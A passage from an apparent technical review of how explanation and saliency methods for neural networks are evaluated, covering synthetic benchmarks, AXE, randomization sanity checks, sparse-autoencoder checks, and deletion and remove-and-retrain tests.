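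*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responded with a way to compare different types of explanation on this task, and concluded that some may be effective after all. The dispute matters because a user with a real classifier, unlike the designer who planted the benchmark's cue, doesn't know where the cue is.

### Tetrominoes on noisy backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built a benchmark to test whether suppressors mislead attribution methods on images. Each image has 64 by 64 pixels and contains one or both of two tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks, in the form of a "T" and an "L". There are four tasks:

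- **Linear:** a "T" near the top left means one class, and an "L" near the bottom right means the other.
- **Multiplicative:** the shapes are in the same places, but they scale the brightness of the background instead of adding to it.
- **Moving:** a "T" or an "L" appears anywhere, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees.
- **XOR:** both shapes appear in every image, each brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match.

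Each task comes with three backgrounds: independent noise in every pixel, smoothed noise, and photographs from the ImageNet collection. There are 12 datasets of 40,000 images. Smoothing turns background pixels into suppressors because a pixel just outside a shape then shares noise with a pixel inside it. A network can subtract one from the other to make the shape easier to detect, just as x₁ − x₂ removes d.

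Clark and colleagues trained a logistic regression for the linear task, and a fully connected network and a convolutional network for all four tasks. They adjusted the strength of the shapes until the models were at least 80 percent accurate, and the final average accuracies were between 85.8 and 100 percent. They then compared 16 attribution methods with four maps that require no classifier, including random numbers and the output of two edge detectors.

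One of their measures is the share of a map's total score that falls on the shapes:

importance mass accuracy = score on shape pixels / score on all pixels

A map can get a perfect score of 1 even if it marks only part of a shape, because a network may not need the whole shape. In the linear task, both locations count as correct because an empty corner is as informative as a filled one. The two shapes cover 512 of the 4,096 pixels, or 12.5 percent, and blurring enlarges them slightly. A map that gave every pixel the same score would therefore get a little over 0.125.

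The methods usually did worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise, and no method was best overall. A simple edge detector beat nearly all of them on the moving and XOR tasks with smoothed backgrounds, probably because smooth noise has few sharp edges apart from those of the shapes. The edge detector does not use the classifier, so a map can score well on this benchmark without containing any information about the model.

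A method can also score badly even though it describes the network correctly. The benchmark treats every background pixel as irrelevant because none is associated with the label. But if the network uses nearby background pixels to cancel noise, the method is right to mark them. To separate such cases from real errors, a researcher would have to alter the background pixels and see whether the output changes. The benchmark does show that a person who reads the highlights as "where the class is visible" will often be wrong.

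Networks with similar accuracy also produced very different maps. Clark and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the moving task, where the shapes had to be unusually conspicuous for the networks to reach the required accuracy.

### Shapes on backgrounds that predict nothing

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, May 2026) presents a benchmark that removes the association between background and class. The paper focuses on class activation maps, the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM. Its benchmark places circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shapes vary in colour, size, angle and position, and some are very small, which makes them difficult for coarse heatmaps.

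All six classes use the same set of backgrounds, and the test images use backgrounds that were absent from training. The four networks tested reached about 99 percent accuracy, compared with roughly 17 percent for guessing, so they must have used the shapes. The accuracy does not show which pixels of a shape they used, because a network might recognise a triangle from its corners alone.

This matters for their measure, the cosine similarity between a heatmap and the full outline or area of the shape. Suppose a network uses only a quarter of a shape's pixels, and a heatmap marks exactly those pixels with equal strength. The heatmap is perfectly faithful, but its cosine similarity is √(1/4), or 0.5. Importance mass accuracy would give it 1.

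Domeniconi and colleagues used the known answers mainly to check tests that don't need them. They produced heatmaps with ten attribution methods and checked whether each test gave better scores to the heatmaps closest to the shapes. Average Drop, a popular test that dims the parts of an image with low scores and records the classifier's loss of confidence, agreed least with the known answers. It also failed to reject a useless map that gave 0.5 to all but two pixels. Tests that delete pixels in order of their scores did better.

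### Removing parts of a bird

The framework that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues published in September 2026 takes its ground truth from interventions. It builds on FunnyBirds, a 2023 dataset of artificial birds whose class depends on the combination of parts such as beak, wings and tail. The importance of part j is

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

where f is the output for the class in question. In a photograph, removing a wing would leave a hole that the network has never seen. The FunnyBirds training set includes birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings is a familiar input. Because the right answer comes from the model's own behaviour, the test also works for a model that is often wrong.

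Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the idea to three other kinds of data. They turned the birds into 47,470 black-and-white silhouettes in 47 classes, and trained a network to classify them. They then traced each silhouette's outline and recorded its distance from the centre, which gives a curve like a time series. For tabular data, they generated about 4 million rows with three features and labelled each row by whether

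0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

Each feature has 101 possible levels from 0 to 1, and an intervention lowers one feature by a single level. Nine attribution methods were compared with these answers, though not every method was tested on every kind of data. The similarity score below measures how much a method's distribution of importance overlaps with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match.

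| Data | Highest similarity | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | Integrated gradients, 0.380 (tied) | LIME, 0.293 |
| Outline curves | RISE, 0.522 | KernelSHAP, 0.007 |
| Tabular | Gradient, 0.980 | LIME, 0.560 |

RISE scores features by masking random parts of the input, and KernelSHAP is a common way to approximate SHAP. On the curves, KernelSHAP had to treat each of up to 1,251 points as a separate feature, and the researchers simplified its reference data to save computing time. Its near-zero score may be partly due to those settings.

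The gradient's success on tabular data is less impressive than it looks because the test lowers a feature by 0.01 and records the change in output, which is almost the definition of a gradient. Integrated gradients scored only 0.642, but it measures a different quantity, the effect of moving all the way from the baseline to the input. For f = min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 1), the test would give both features a true importance of 0 and mark integrated gradients' score of 0.5 for each as wrong.

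The ranking also depends on the measure. LIME had the lowest similarity on silhouettes, but it was best at separating relevant pixels from irrelevant ones. It scored 0.932, compared with 0.510 for integrated gradients and 0.5 for random maps. LIME's patches separated the bird from the background, but LIME assigned the wrong amounts of importance to the bird's parts.

### Judging explanations without ground truth

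Rawal and colleagues propose to do without ground truth altogether. Their method, AXE, rates an explanation by how well the features it ranks highest predict the model's output. It also avoids altered inputs, since these may be unrealistic. For each input, AXE works as follows:

1. Take the n features with the largest scores in the explanation.
2. Using only those features, find the k most similar examples in the dataset.
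3. Predict the model's output for the input from its outputs for those k examples.

The AXE score is the share of inputs for which this prediction is right. Each input has its own set of top features, so the score evaluates the individual explanations rather than a single simple copy of the model.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, tested AXE on models built to mislead LIME or SHAP. Each model started as a classifier that used only race or gender. An attack from 2019 then made it use one or two harmless features instead on the unrealistic inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. On real inputs, the altered model still relied on race or gender and made nearly the same predictions as the original, but LIME or SHAP would report that it relied on the harmless features.

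The researchers made ten such models from three datasets on credit and crime. For each, they wrote one set of explanations that named the protected feature and others that named a harmless feature. A good test should rate the explanations that name the protected feature higher.

| Test | Wrong preference, out of 10 models |
|---|---|
| AXE | 0 |
| Change in output after altering the top feature | 3 |
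| Change in output after altering an unimportant feature | 7 |

Correct explanations had AXE scores between 0.955 and 1, and false ones had scores between 0.680 and 0.765. The other two tests failed partly because they also rely on altered inputs, and the models were designed to mislead on those inputs.

This experiment was itself a planted-answer test, since the researchers knew which feature each model used. It was also an easy case for AXE, because that feature determined almost every output and the harmless features did not predict the output well. The explanations were written by hand. All the data were tabular, and similar examples are much harder to find when the features are thousands of pixels.

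AXE has trouble distinguishing between features that carry the same information. In the scans where lesion and tag always occur together, either one predicts the tag classifier's output perfectly, so AXE would give the top score both to an explanation that names the tag and to one that names the lesion. Only a scan with one feature and not the other could show which explanation is correct, and AXE rules out creating such a scan.

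In the suppressor example, AXE with n = 1 supports the view of Haufe and colleagues. An explanation that ranks x₂ first scores about 50 percent, and one that ranks x₁ first scores up to 63 percent. With n = 2, every explanation includes both features and gets the same score, so the result depends on n, which the user has to choose.

### From artificial data to real images

Failures on artificial data generalize better than successes. If a method marks irrelevant pixels in a simple picture where the answer is known, that disproves the claim that it always marks the right ones. Haufe and colleagues therefore value benchmarks for finding counterexamples, but say that benchmarks can only partly validate a method because none covers the full variety of real data. Even a failure may not matter for a particular use. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that an artificial benchmark could be too strict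 and lead people to reject a method that would have worked well for them.

In real photographs, unlike in these benchmarks, a network may use the background, so an outline of the object is no longer the right answer. Several cues may also each be enough to identify the class, so removing any one of them has little effect. Domeniconi and colleagues note that their shapes lack the variety of natural scenes. Planting a cue in real images, as Adebayo and colleagues did, keeps the natural textures, but tests only whether a method finds the planted cue.

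Only one of these studies directly compares results on artificial and real data. It uses tables, and the differences between methods on the artificial data did not carry over to the real data. Katakam tested five methods on artificial data with 20 features, of which five or six mattered. On the task with interactions between features, the average rank correlation with the true scores ranged from 0.230 for LIME to 0.534 for Katakam's own method. On two real datasets, a test that removes the top features and retrains the model separated the five methods by less than 3 percent. LIME did best on one of the real datasets, and Katakam's method came last on the other. However, the two tests measure different things, since the test on artificial data checks individual explanations and the retraining test checks an average ranking for the whole dataset.

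Domeniconi and colleagues combined several tests that need no ground truth into a single score, ARCC, and confirmed that it agreed with the known answers on their artificial shapes. They then used it to rate heatmaps for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. DeepLIFT, which compares a network's internal activity with its activity at a baseline, got the highest score of all on one network, 0.54, but only 0.07 on another. If ARCC is as reliable for photographs as it was for shapes, a method that works well for one network may be a poor choice for another. Nobody can check ARCC's reliability for photographs without knowing what the networks use in them.

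## Randomization tests of whether a saliency map depends on the model

Nobody can list the right influence scores for an ordinary photograph, but researchers can check a weaker requirement that needs no ground truth. If a saliency map describes what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, based two tests on this idea. Their argument has three premises:

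1. What a network has learned is stored in its parameters, so replacing them with random numbers destroys it.
2. An explanation of what the network learned must change when that learning is gone.
3. The maps from some attribution methods do not change.

It follows that those maps do not explain what the network learned. A developer could not use them to find a fault in a network, because the maps would look the same without the fault. Later critics have questioned all three premises.

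### Random weights and permuted labels

In the parameter test, Adebayo and colleagues started with a trained network and its saliency map for an image. They replaced the output layer's weights with random numbers, then did the same to each layer below in turn until no trained weights remained. After each step they recalculated the map and compared it with the original. In a variant, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others trained. They used Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks that recognize handwritten digits or items of clothing.

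The label test used a new network, trained on shuffled labels until it reproduced them for more than 95 percent of the training images. Since the images no longer predicted the labels, the network could only memorise the labels, and it did no better than chance on new images. Both networks in this comparison were trained, so a difference between their maps cannot be a side effect of untrained weights.

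The comparison used four measures of similarity. Two are rank correlations, one of the signed scores and one of their absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows. The fourth, HOG, compares the directions of the edges in the two maps. To calibrate the measures, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 images with random noise, and the average for each measure was within 0.002 of zero.

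| Method | After randomizing the weights | After training on permuted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changes | The map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | The map changes | The map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but most of the digit still scores positive |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | The outline stays and the signs change | The outline stays and the signs change |

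Maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which builds on guided backpropagation, also stayed the same when the weights were random. Guided backpropagation gave virtually the same map for a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays as for one with entirely random weights.

Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the table suggests. By SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 were among those that changed least, as were those of the two methods that failed.

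Integrated gradients and gradient times input are harder to judge. The rank correlation of their signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the correlation of the absolute scores stayed high, and a person could still make out the bird in the photograph after several randomization steps, because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose a white digit with pixel value 1 covers a fifth of a black image with pixel value 0, and two networks have unrelated, normally distributed gradients. Their gradient-times-input maps are both blank wherever the image is black, so anyone who looks only at the shape of either map sees mostly the digit. The shared blank area also raises the correlation between the maps' absolute scores to about 0.58, even though the correlation between their signed scores is 0.

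### Why some maps resemble edge detectors

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier or training data. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output still looks strikingly similar to some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. People may also mistake an edge map for a good explanation, because they expect the evidence for "bird" to be at the bird's outline.

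A network can produce edges in a map without having learned anything. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that slides one 3-by-3 filter w over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Away from the border, the gradient for the pixel at (i, j) is

Σₖ Σₗ a(i + k, j + l) · w(k, l)

where k and l run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 at positions where the ReLU is on and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform region, the ReLUs are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, some are on and others off, and the gradient differs. The edges show up even if the filter weights are random.

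Guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and others that reached this conclusion for random networks under certain conditions. A single layer of random units shows how this can happen. Let unit k output hₖ = ReLU(wₖ · x), and let the class score be Σ vₖhₖ, where the weights vₖ are random and equally likely to be positive or negative. The ordinary gradient is the sum of vₖwₖ over the active units. Terms with positive and negative vₖ cancel on average, which leaves noise.

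Guided backpropagation drops the terms with negative vₖ, so this cancellation no longer occurs. It sums the vectors wₖ of the remaining active units, all with positive multipliers. A unit is active only if wₖ points within 90 degrees of x, so the sum tends to point in the direction of x. With normally distributed weights, its expected value is proportional to x. With enough units, the sum is therefore close to a scaled copy of the input, whichever class the score belongs to.

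### Images on which the right map may stay the same

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, question the second premise. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A correct map for a trained network marks the digit, and a random network that passes the image on fairly intact might also respond mainly to it. The two maps would then match even if the attribution method were perfect. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem, since many show a single centred object.

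In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher uses to test it. Yona and Greenfeld therefore propose to average the effect of training over all tasks t in which an image x could occur:

Σₜ P(t | x) · [map(x, network trained on t) − map(x, random network)]

They then designed tasks in which the trained network should ignore part of the image. In one, the network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, the images showed a digit, sometimes with a rectangle or circle added. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both with 99 percent accuracy. For a third task, they paired photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group.

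Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks. For the pair of photographs, guided backpropagation's map of the trained network marked only the espresso, while its map of a random network marked both pictures. This disproves the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. However, the evidence is example images rather than similarity scores, and Yona and Greenfeld accept that on ordinary digits its maps for trained and random networks are nearly the same. A user who has only such a map still cannot tell whether the network learned anything.

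Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the checks on text classifiers in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* and found that the conclusions about images did not directly apply to text.

### What survives when only the top layers are random

The first premise holds only if randomization destroys what the network learned. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that randomizing the network from the top down leaves much of what it learned in place. If the trained lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no random layer above them can respond to it, so a faithful map should give the lake a score of 0 both before and after randomization.

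Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay strong. Suppose one unit is ten times as active as another, and both feed into a third unit whose weights are drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. When the more active unit's contribution is positive, the less active unit's contribution exceeds it only about 3 percent of the time. The same regions of the image therefore tend to dominate the output when the weights are random.

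Some networks, such as ResNets, also have skip connections, which carry a copy of a layer's input past the layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized a late layer of a ResNet, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original scores, and the saliency map hardly changed. A saliency method whose map changed completely would have exaggerated the effect of the randomization on the network.

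These arguments explain why maps stay similar while some layers are still trained. They are a weaker defense of guided backpropagation, whose maps in the 2018 tests were unchanged even when every weight was random.

### How noise earns a good score

The similarity measures have a flaw that affects the third premise. SSIM multiplies a term for brightness by

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a window, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. Two maps of independent noise have a covariance of 0, so their similarity is close to 0, which the test counts as the best possible result. A procedure that ignored the network and drew fresh random numbers each time would pass.

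Noise can also hide a failure. Suppose a method produces the same pattern for every network and adds fresh noise with nine times the pattern's variance. Ignoring C, this term is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, so the map seems to depend heavily on the weights even though its only meaningful part never changes. Binder and colleagues point out that gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which may help explain the gradient's good results.

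They compared the ranking with one from an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. Starting with the highest-scoring patches, they replaced 30 patches of each image with blurred copies and recorded how far the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation did better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, the reverse of the randomization result. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also did better than those three. LRP passes the class score back through the network and divides each unit's share among its inputs according to their contributions.

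That result does not show that guided backpropagation depends on the network. Blurring removes edges, and many classifiers rely on edges, so a map that only traced them might also score well. Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomization test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that do respond.

### Two revised tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the parameter test. They also objected that the original procedure rescaled each map by its smallest and largest values, which vary almost arbitrarily between methods and can distort the comparison.

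Their first revision compares maps averaged over 50 noisy copies of the image, and randomizes the network from the bottom layer up. With less noise in the maps, the gradient and SmoothGrad looked considerably less sensitive to the weights, while the result for guided backpropagation barely changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

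The other revision drops similarity measures altogether. It sorts a map's scores into bins and calculates the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. The result is the relative increase in entropy after randomizing the whole network:

(H_random − H_trained) / H_trained

The reasoning is that a random network's behavior is more disordered, so a faithful map of it should be too. By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad. No method was best on every network and dataset, and in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below a map of random numbers.

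Entropy is also limited because it doesn't measure where the scores are. If randomization moved a bright patch from one corner to the opposite corner and changed nothing else, the entropy would stay the same and the method would get 0.

Hedström and colleagues also measured how consistently each version of the test behaved under small and large disturbances, on a scale where 1 is perfect. One revised version ranked first in all 16 comparisons, often by a small margin, with scores between 0.55 and 0.74. They also report that every attribution method's output changed to some degree under randomization, so all of the methods pass a yes-or-no test. Adebayo and colleagues had seen no change in guided backpropagation, so even a yes-or-no result depends on how much change is required to pass.

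### Results on newer networks and methods

Researchers still run the parameter test on new attribution methods, and the choice of similarity measure still affects the result. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested a variant of LRP by randomizing the last three layers of an image network. The similarity was about 0.99 by HOG and 1.00 by rank correlation, but only 0.45 to 0.56 by SSIM.

*qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows the opposite problem, a high similarity between maps that have little in common. It describes a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, with a built-in heatmap. After randomization, the cosine similarity between the old and new heatmaps was 0.963. But the overlap between their top 10 percent of patches was only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, and their rank correlation was negative. Cosine similarity is misleading here because all the scores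 are positive. Two unrelated maps whose scores vary by about 20 percent around the same average also have a cosine similarity of about 0.96.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) separates the map from the calculation that produces it. Methods such as LRP send the class score back along many paths through the network, and the map shows only where the paths end. The paper compares distributions over whole paths. In a randomized vision transformer, the paths differed from those in the trained network about as much as the paths in two random networks differ from each other. The map changed much less. The rank correlation between the trained and random versions was 0.454, the highest of all the methods tested. The paper still counts this as a failure of the map, which is reasonable because the map is all that a user sees.

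Other researchers have applied the idea to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct a language model's internal activity from a few active units at a time, in the hope that each unit stands for one concept. A language model then describes each unit, and a score measures how well the description predicts which text activates the unit.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained such autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized copies of those models. The description scores were often similar, especially for the larger models. A control that fed the trained model meaningless noise in place of words scored near chance, so the measure does detect some structure. But the scores did not reflect a difference in what the autoencoders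 had learned. Units from the random models tended to respond to one word or word fragment, while units from the later layers of trained models responded to more varied text.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values.

| Measure | Partly random autoencoder | Fully trained autoencoder |
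|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activity | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of the descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few units | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Another test used artificial activity built from 3,200 known components, most of them rare. Three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the components, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71 percent of the variance. Good scores on the usual measures are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses.

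*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making such comparisons routine. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found that a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people. The paper treats a randomized network as a null hypothesis, so a finding about a trained network counts only if it is clearly stronger than what the same analysis finds in the randomized one. It calls this a low bar and also suggests comparing against partly trained networks or networks in which only one block is random.

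### What a failure or a pass establishes

A method that fails a randomization test is unsuitable for any task that depends on what the model learned, such as debugging it or auditing its reasons. The case against the method is strongest when no trained weights remain and the image contains something that the trained network ignores. The method's maps may still have other uses. Adebayo and colleagues note that they can reveal something about the network's architecture, which affects the output even before training.

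Passing a randomization test shows only that the map depends on the model's weights. If someone reversed the sign of every score in a perfectly correct map, the reversed map would change exactly as much as the correct one when the weights were randomized. It would pass every similarity test that the correct map passes, even though it would present all the evidence for a class as evidence against it. Sarpong and Commey accordingly call the randomization checks necessary but not sufficient.

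Researchers can also modify a method so that it passes the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) did this for gradient times input and LRP by comparing the gradients of all the classes and setting some pixels to zero. The change may improve the maps, but passing the test does not by itself show that. Some papers conclude more from a pass than it supports. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that the maps of another transformer changed under randomization and concluded that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

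*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compares heatmaps from 11 image networks with outlines of animals or diseased areas. Networks pretrained on another large image collection usually had maps that depended more on the learned weights, but these maps did not consistently match the outlines better. On X-rays of collapsed lungs, at most about 3 percent of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside the outlined area, even though most of the networks detected the condition fairly well. Agreement with the outlines measures plausibility, so this mismatch alone does not show that the maps are wrong.

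Heatmaps of chest X-rays have also passed the randomization test without revealing the classifier's errors. To find out whether the highlighted pixels affect a network's predictions, researchers have to change those pixels. They can then run the trained network on the altered images or, as in a test called ROAR, train a new network on them.

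## Deletion tests of whether the highlighted pixels matter

If a saliency map marks the pixels that a classifier relies on, removing those pixels should lower the class score quickly. Like the randomization tests, this deletion test needs no ground truth. It could also help users choose between attribution methods, which often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

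### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test replaces the highest-ranked pixels with a baseline value, then the next highest, and so on until nothing of the original image remains. The class scores after each step form a curve, and a lower curve means a better ranking. An insertion test starts from a picture made only of baseline values and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a higher curve is better. For an image with d pixels, the average heights of the curves are

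deletion = (1/d) Σᵢ S(x with the top i pixels replaced)

insertion = (1/d) Σᵢ S(baseline picture with the top i pixels restored)

Suppose an image's four patches add 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the class score, and replacing a patch with the baseline removes its contribution.

| Test and order | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, correct order | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 |
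| Deletion, reversed order | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Insertion, correct order | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Insertion, reversed order | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

The correct order does best on both tests, but the tests don't measure the size of the influence scores. A map with scores of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 would therefore do as well as one with the correct scores.

The main objection to deletion tests is that a real network's score is not a simple sum. A photograph with thousands of grey pixels scattered over it is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output for it may be arbitrary. The class score may therefore fall because the deleted pixels were evidence for the class, or just because the altered picture is so different from the training images.

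### ROAR: removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, answered this objection by training new networks on the altered pictures, which are then no longer unfamiliar. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Train a network and calculate a saliency map for every training and test image.
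2. In each image, replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from random starting weights on the altered training images.
4. Measure their average accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall in accuracy means a better attribution method.

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three collections of photographs: ImageNet, Birdsnap (birds) and Food 101 (dishes). As controls, they ranked pixels at random and with an edge detector, neither of which uses the network.

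The random ranking shows how much retraining matters. The original network classified 76.68 percent of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a randomly chosen 90 percent of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent, but networks trained on such pictures reached 63.53 percent. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed to identify the class, but the original network could not use it.

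The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks, in percent, after the removal of 90 percent of the pixels:

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
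| VarGrad | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse here than a random ranking, and plain SmoothGrad did not help. But two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than every other method. Both start with the gradient maps of 15 noisy copies of an image. Squared SmoothGrad squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of each pixel's score across the copies.

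The three basic methods did poorly partly because their scores can be negative. A pixel with a strongly negative score ranks last and stays in the picture, although the network may depend on it heavily. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, so that only their size mattered, the basic methods did slightly better than random. Squaring does not explain the much larger gains of squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, and they left that question open. They noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

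Hooker and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, keeping only the top-ranked pixels, so that a good method should preserve accuracy. With 10 percent of the pixels left, ImageNet accuracy was 70.38 percent for integrated gradients, 63.60 percent for random pixels and 53.38 percent for VarGrad. VarGrad, the best method in the removal test, was therefore worse than random selection in this one, probably because scattered pixels show the whole picture coarsely, while clustered pixels show only part of it. They consider the keeping test less informative because most methods scored within a narrow range.

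### A test with 16 features

To check ROAR itself, Hooker and colleagues generated data in which the right ranking was known. Each example has 16 features,

x = a · z/10 + d · η + ε/10

and its label depends on whether z is positive. The fixed vector a is zero except in its first four entries, so only four features contain information about the label. The disturbance η affects all 16 through the fixed vector d, and ε is separate noise for each feature.

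One experiment fitted a linear model and removed the features in the correct order, at random, or in exactly the wrong order, with the 12 uninformative features first. In the wrong order, accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, so the test made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75 percent of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

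This example favours ROAR only if the 12 features count as unimportant. They are suppressors, like x₂ in the earlier model f = x₁ − x₂, because a model can use them to cancel η. A linear model fitted to these data will generally give them nonzero weights, so removing them changes its predictions. But a model retrained without them can cancel η using the four informative features alone. The test without retraining therefore detects the original model's real dependence on the 12 features, while ROAR measures whether they are needed to predict the label.

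### The retrained network is a different model

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they evaluate is not the one that produced the maps. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not drop, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels contain the same information.

The second possibility can make a correct map look wrong. A correct map for the tag classifier ranks the hospital tag first. But once the tag is removed from all the scans, a new classifier can learn to use the lesion and be just as accurate. ROAR would then suggest that the tag was unimportant, although the original classifier used nothing else.

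Hooker and colleagues measure accuracy at several levels of removal so that they can tell from a sharp drop when the last of several redundant features has been removed. That does not help here, because a correct map gives the lesion a score of 0, so its place in the ranking is arbitrary. They also recommend removing, before retraining, any features the model is known to ignore. This would solve the problem for a small decision tree but not for a deep network, because nobody has a list of the features a deep network ignores.

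### Class information in the shape of the gap

Retraining also creates a problem that the original deletion test does not have. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that the new network can learn from the shape of the removed area. Suppose the task is to tell if an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and the test replaces it with a grey patch. The new network can still solve the task by detecting which side the patch is on.

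Rong and colleagues express this with mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the amount that knowing A reveals about B. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels are gone, and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second term is the class information in the mask. The last term is the class information the mask would add once the altered image is known.

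In the left-or-right task, the remaining pixels contain 0 bits about the class and the mask contains 1 bit. If the mask is visible as a grey patch, the image already shows it, so the last term is 0. The total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy, so the correct map gets the worst possible ROAR score. If the replacement hid the mask completely, the last term would be 1 and the total would be 0.

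Rong and colleagues therefore fill each gap by interpolating from the surrounding pixels and adding a little noise, which makes the mask harder to detect. With this change, attribution methods ranked much more consistently whether the most important or the least important pixels were removed first. Retraining also made little difference to the results, so their test, ROAD (remove and debias), skips it, which saves up to 99 percent of the computation and means that the test evaluates the original network. Interpolation depends on neighbouring pixels having similar values, and *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that ROAD is therefore limited to images.

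### Why blurring a map improves its score

Hooker and colleagues' observation that the best methods removed whole objects suggests another explanation for their success. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels that use no information about the network. One removes random single pixels, and the other removes a random rectangle of the same total area. On photographs of 200 kinds of bird, the retrained networks had these accuracies:

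| Share of pixels removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

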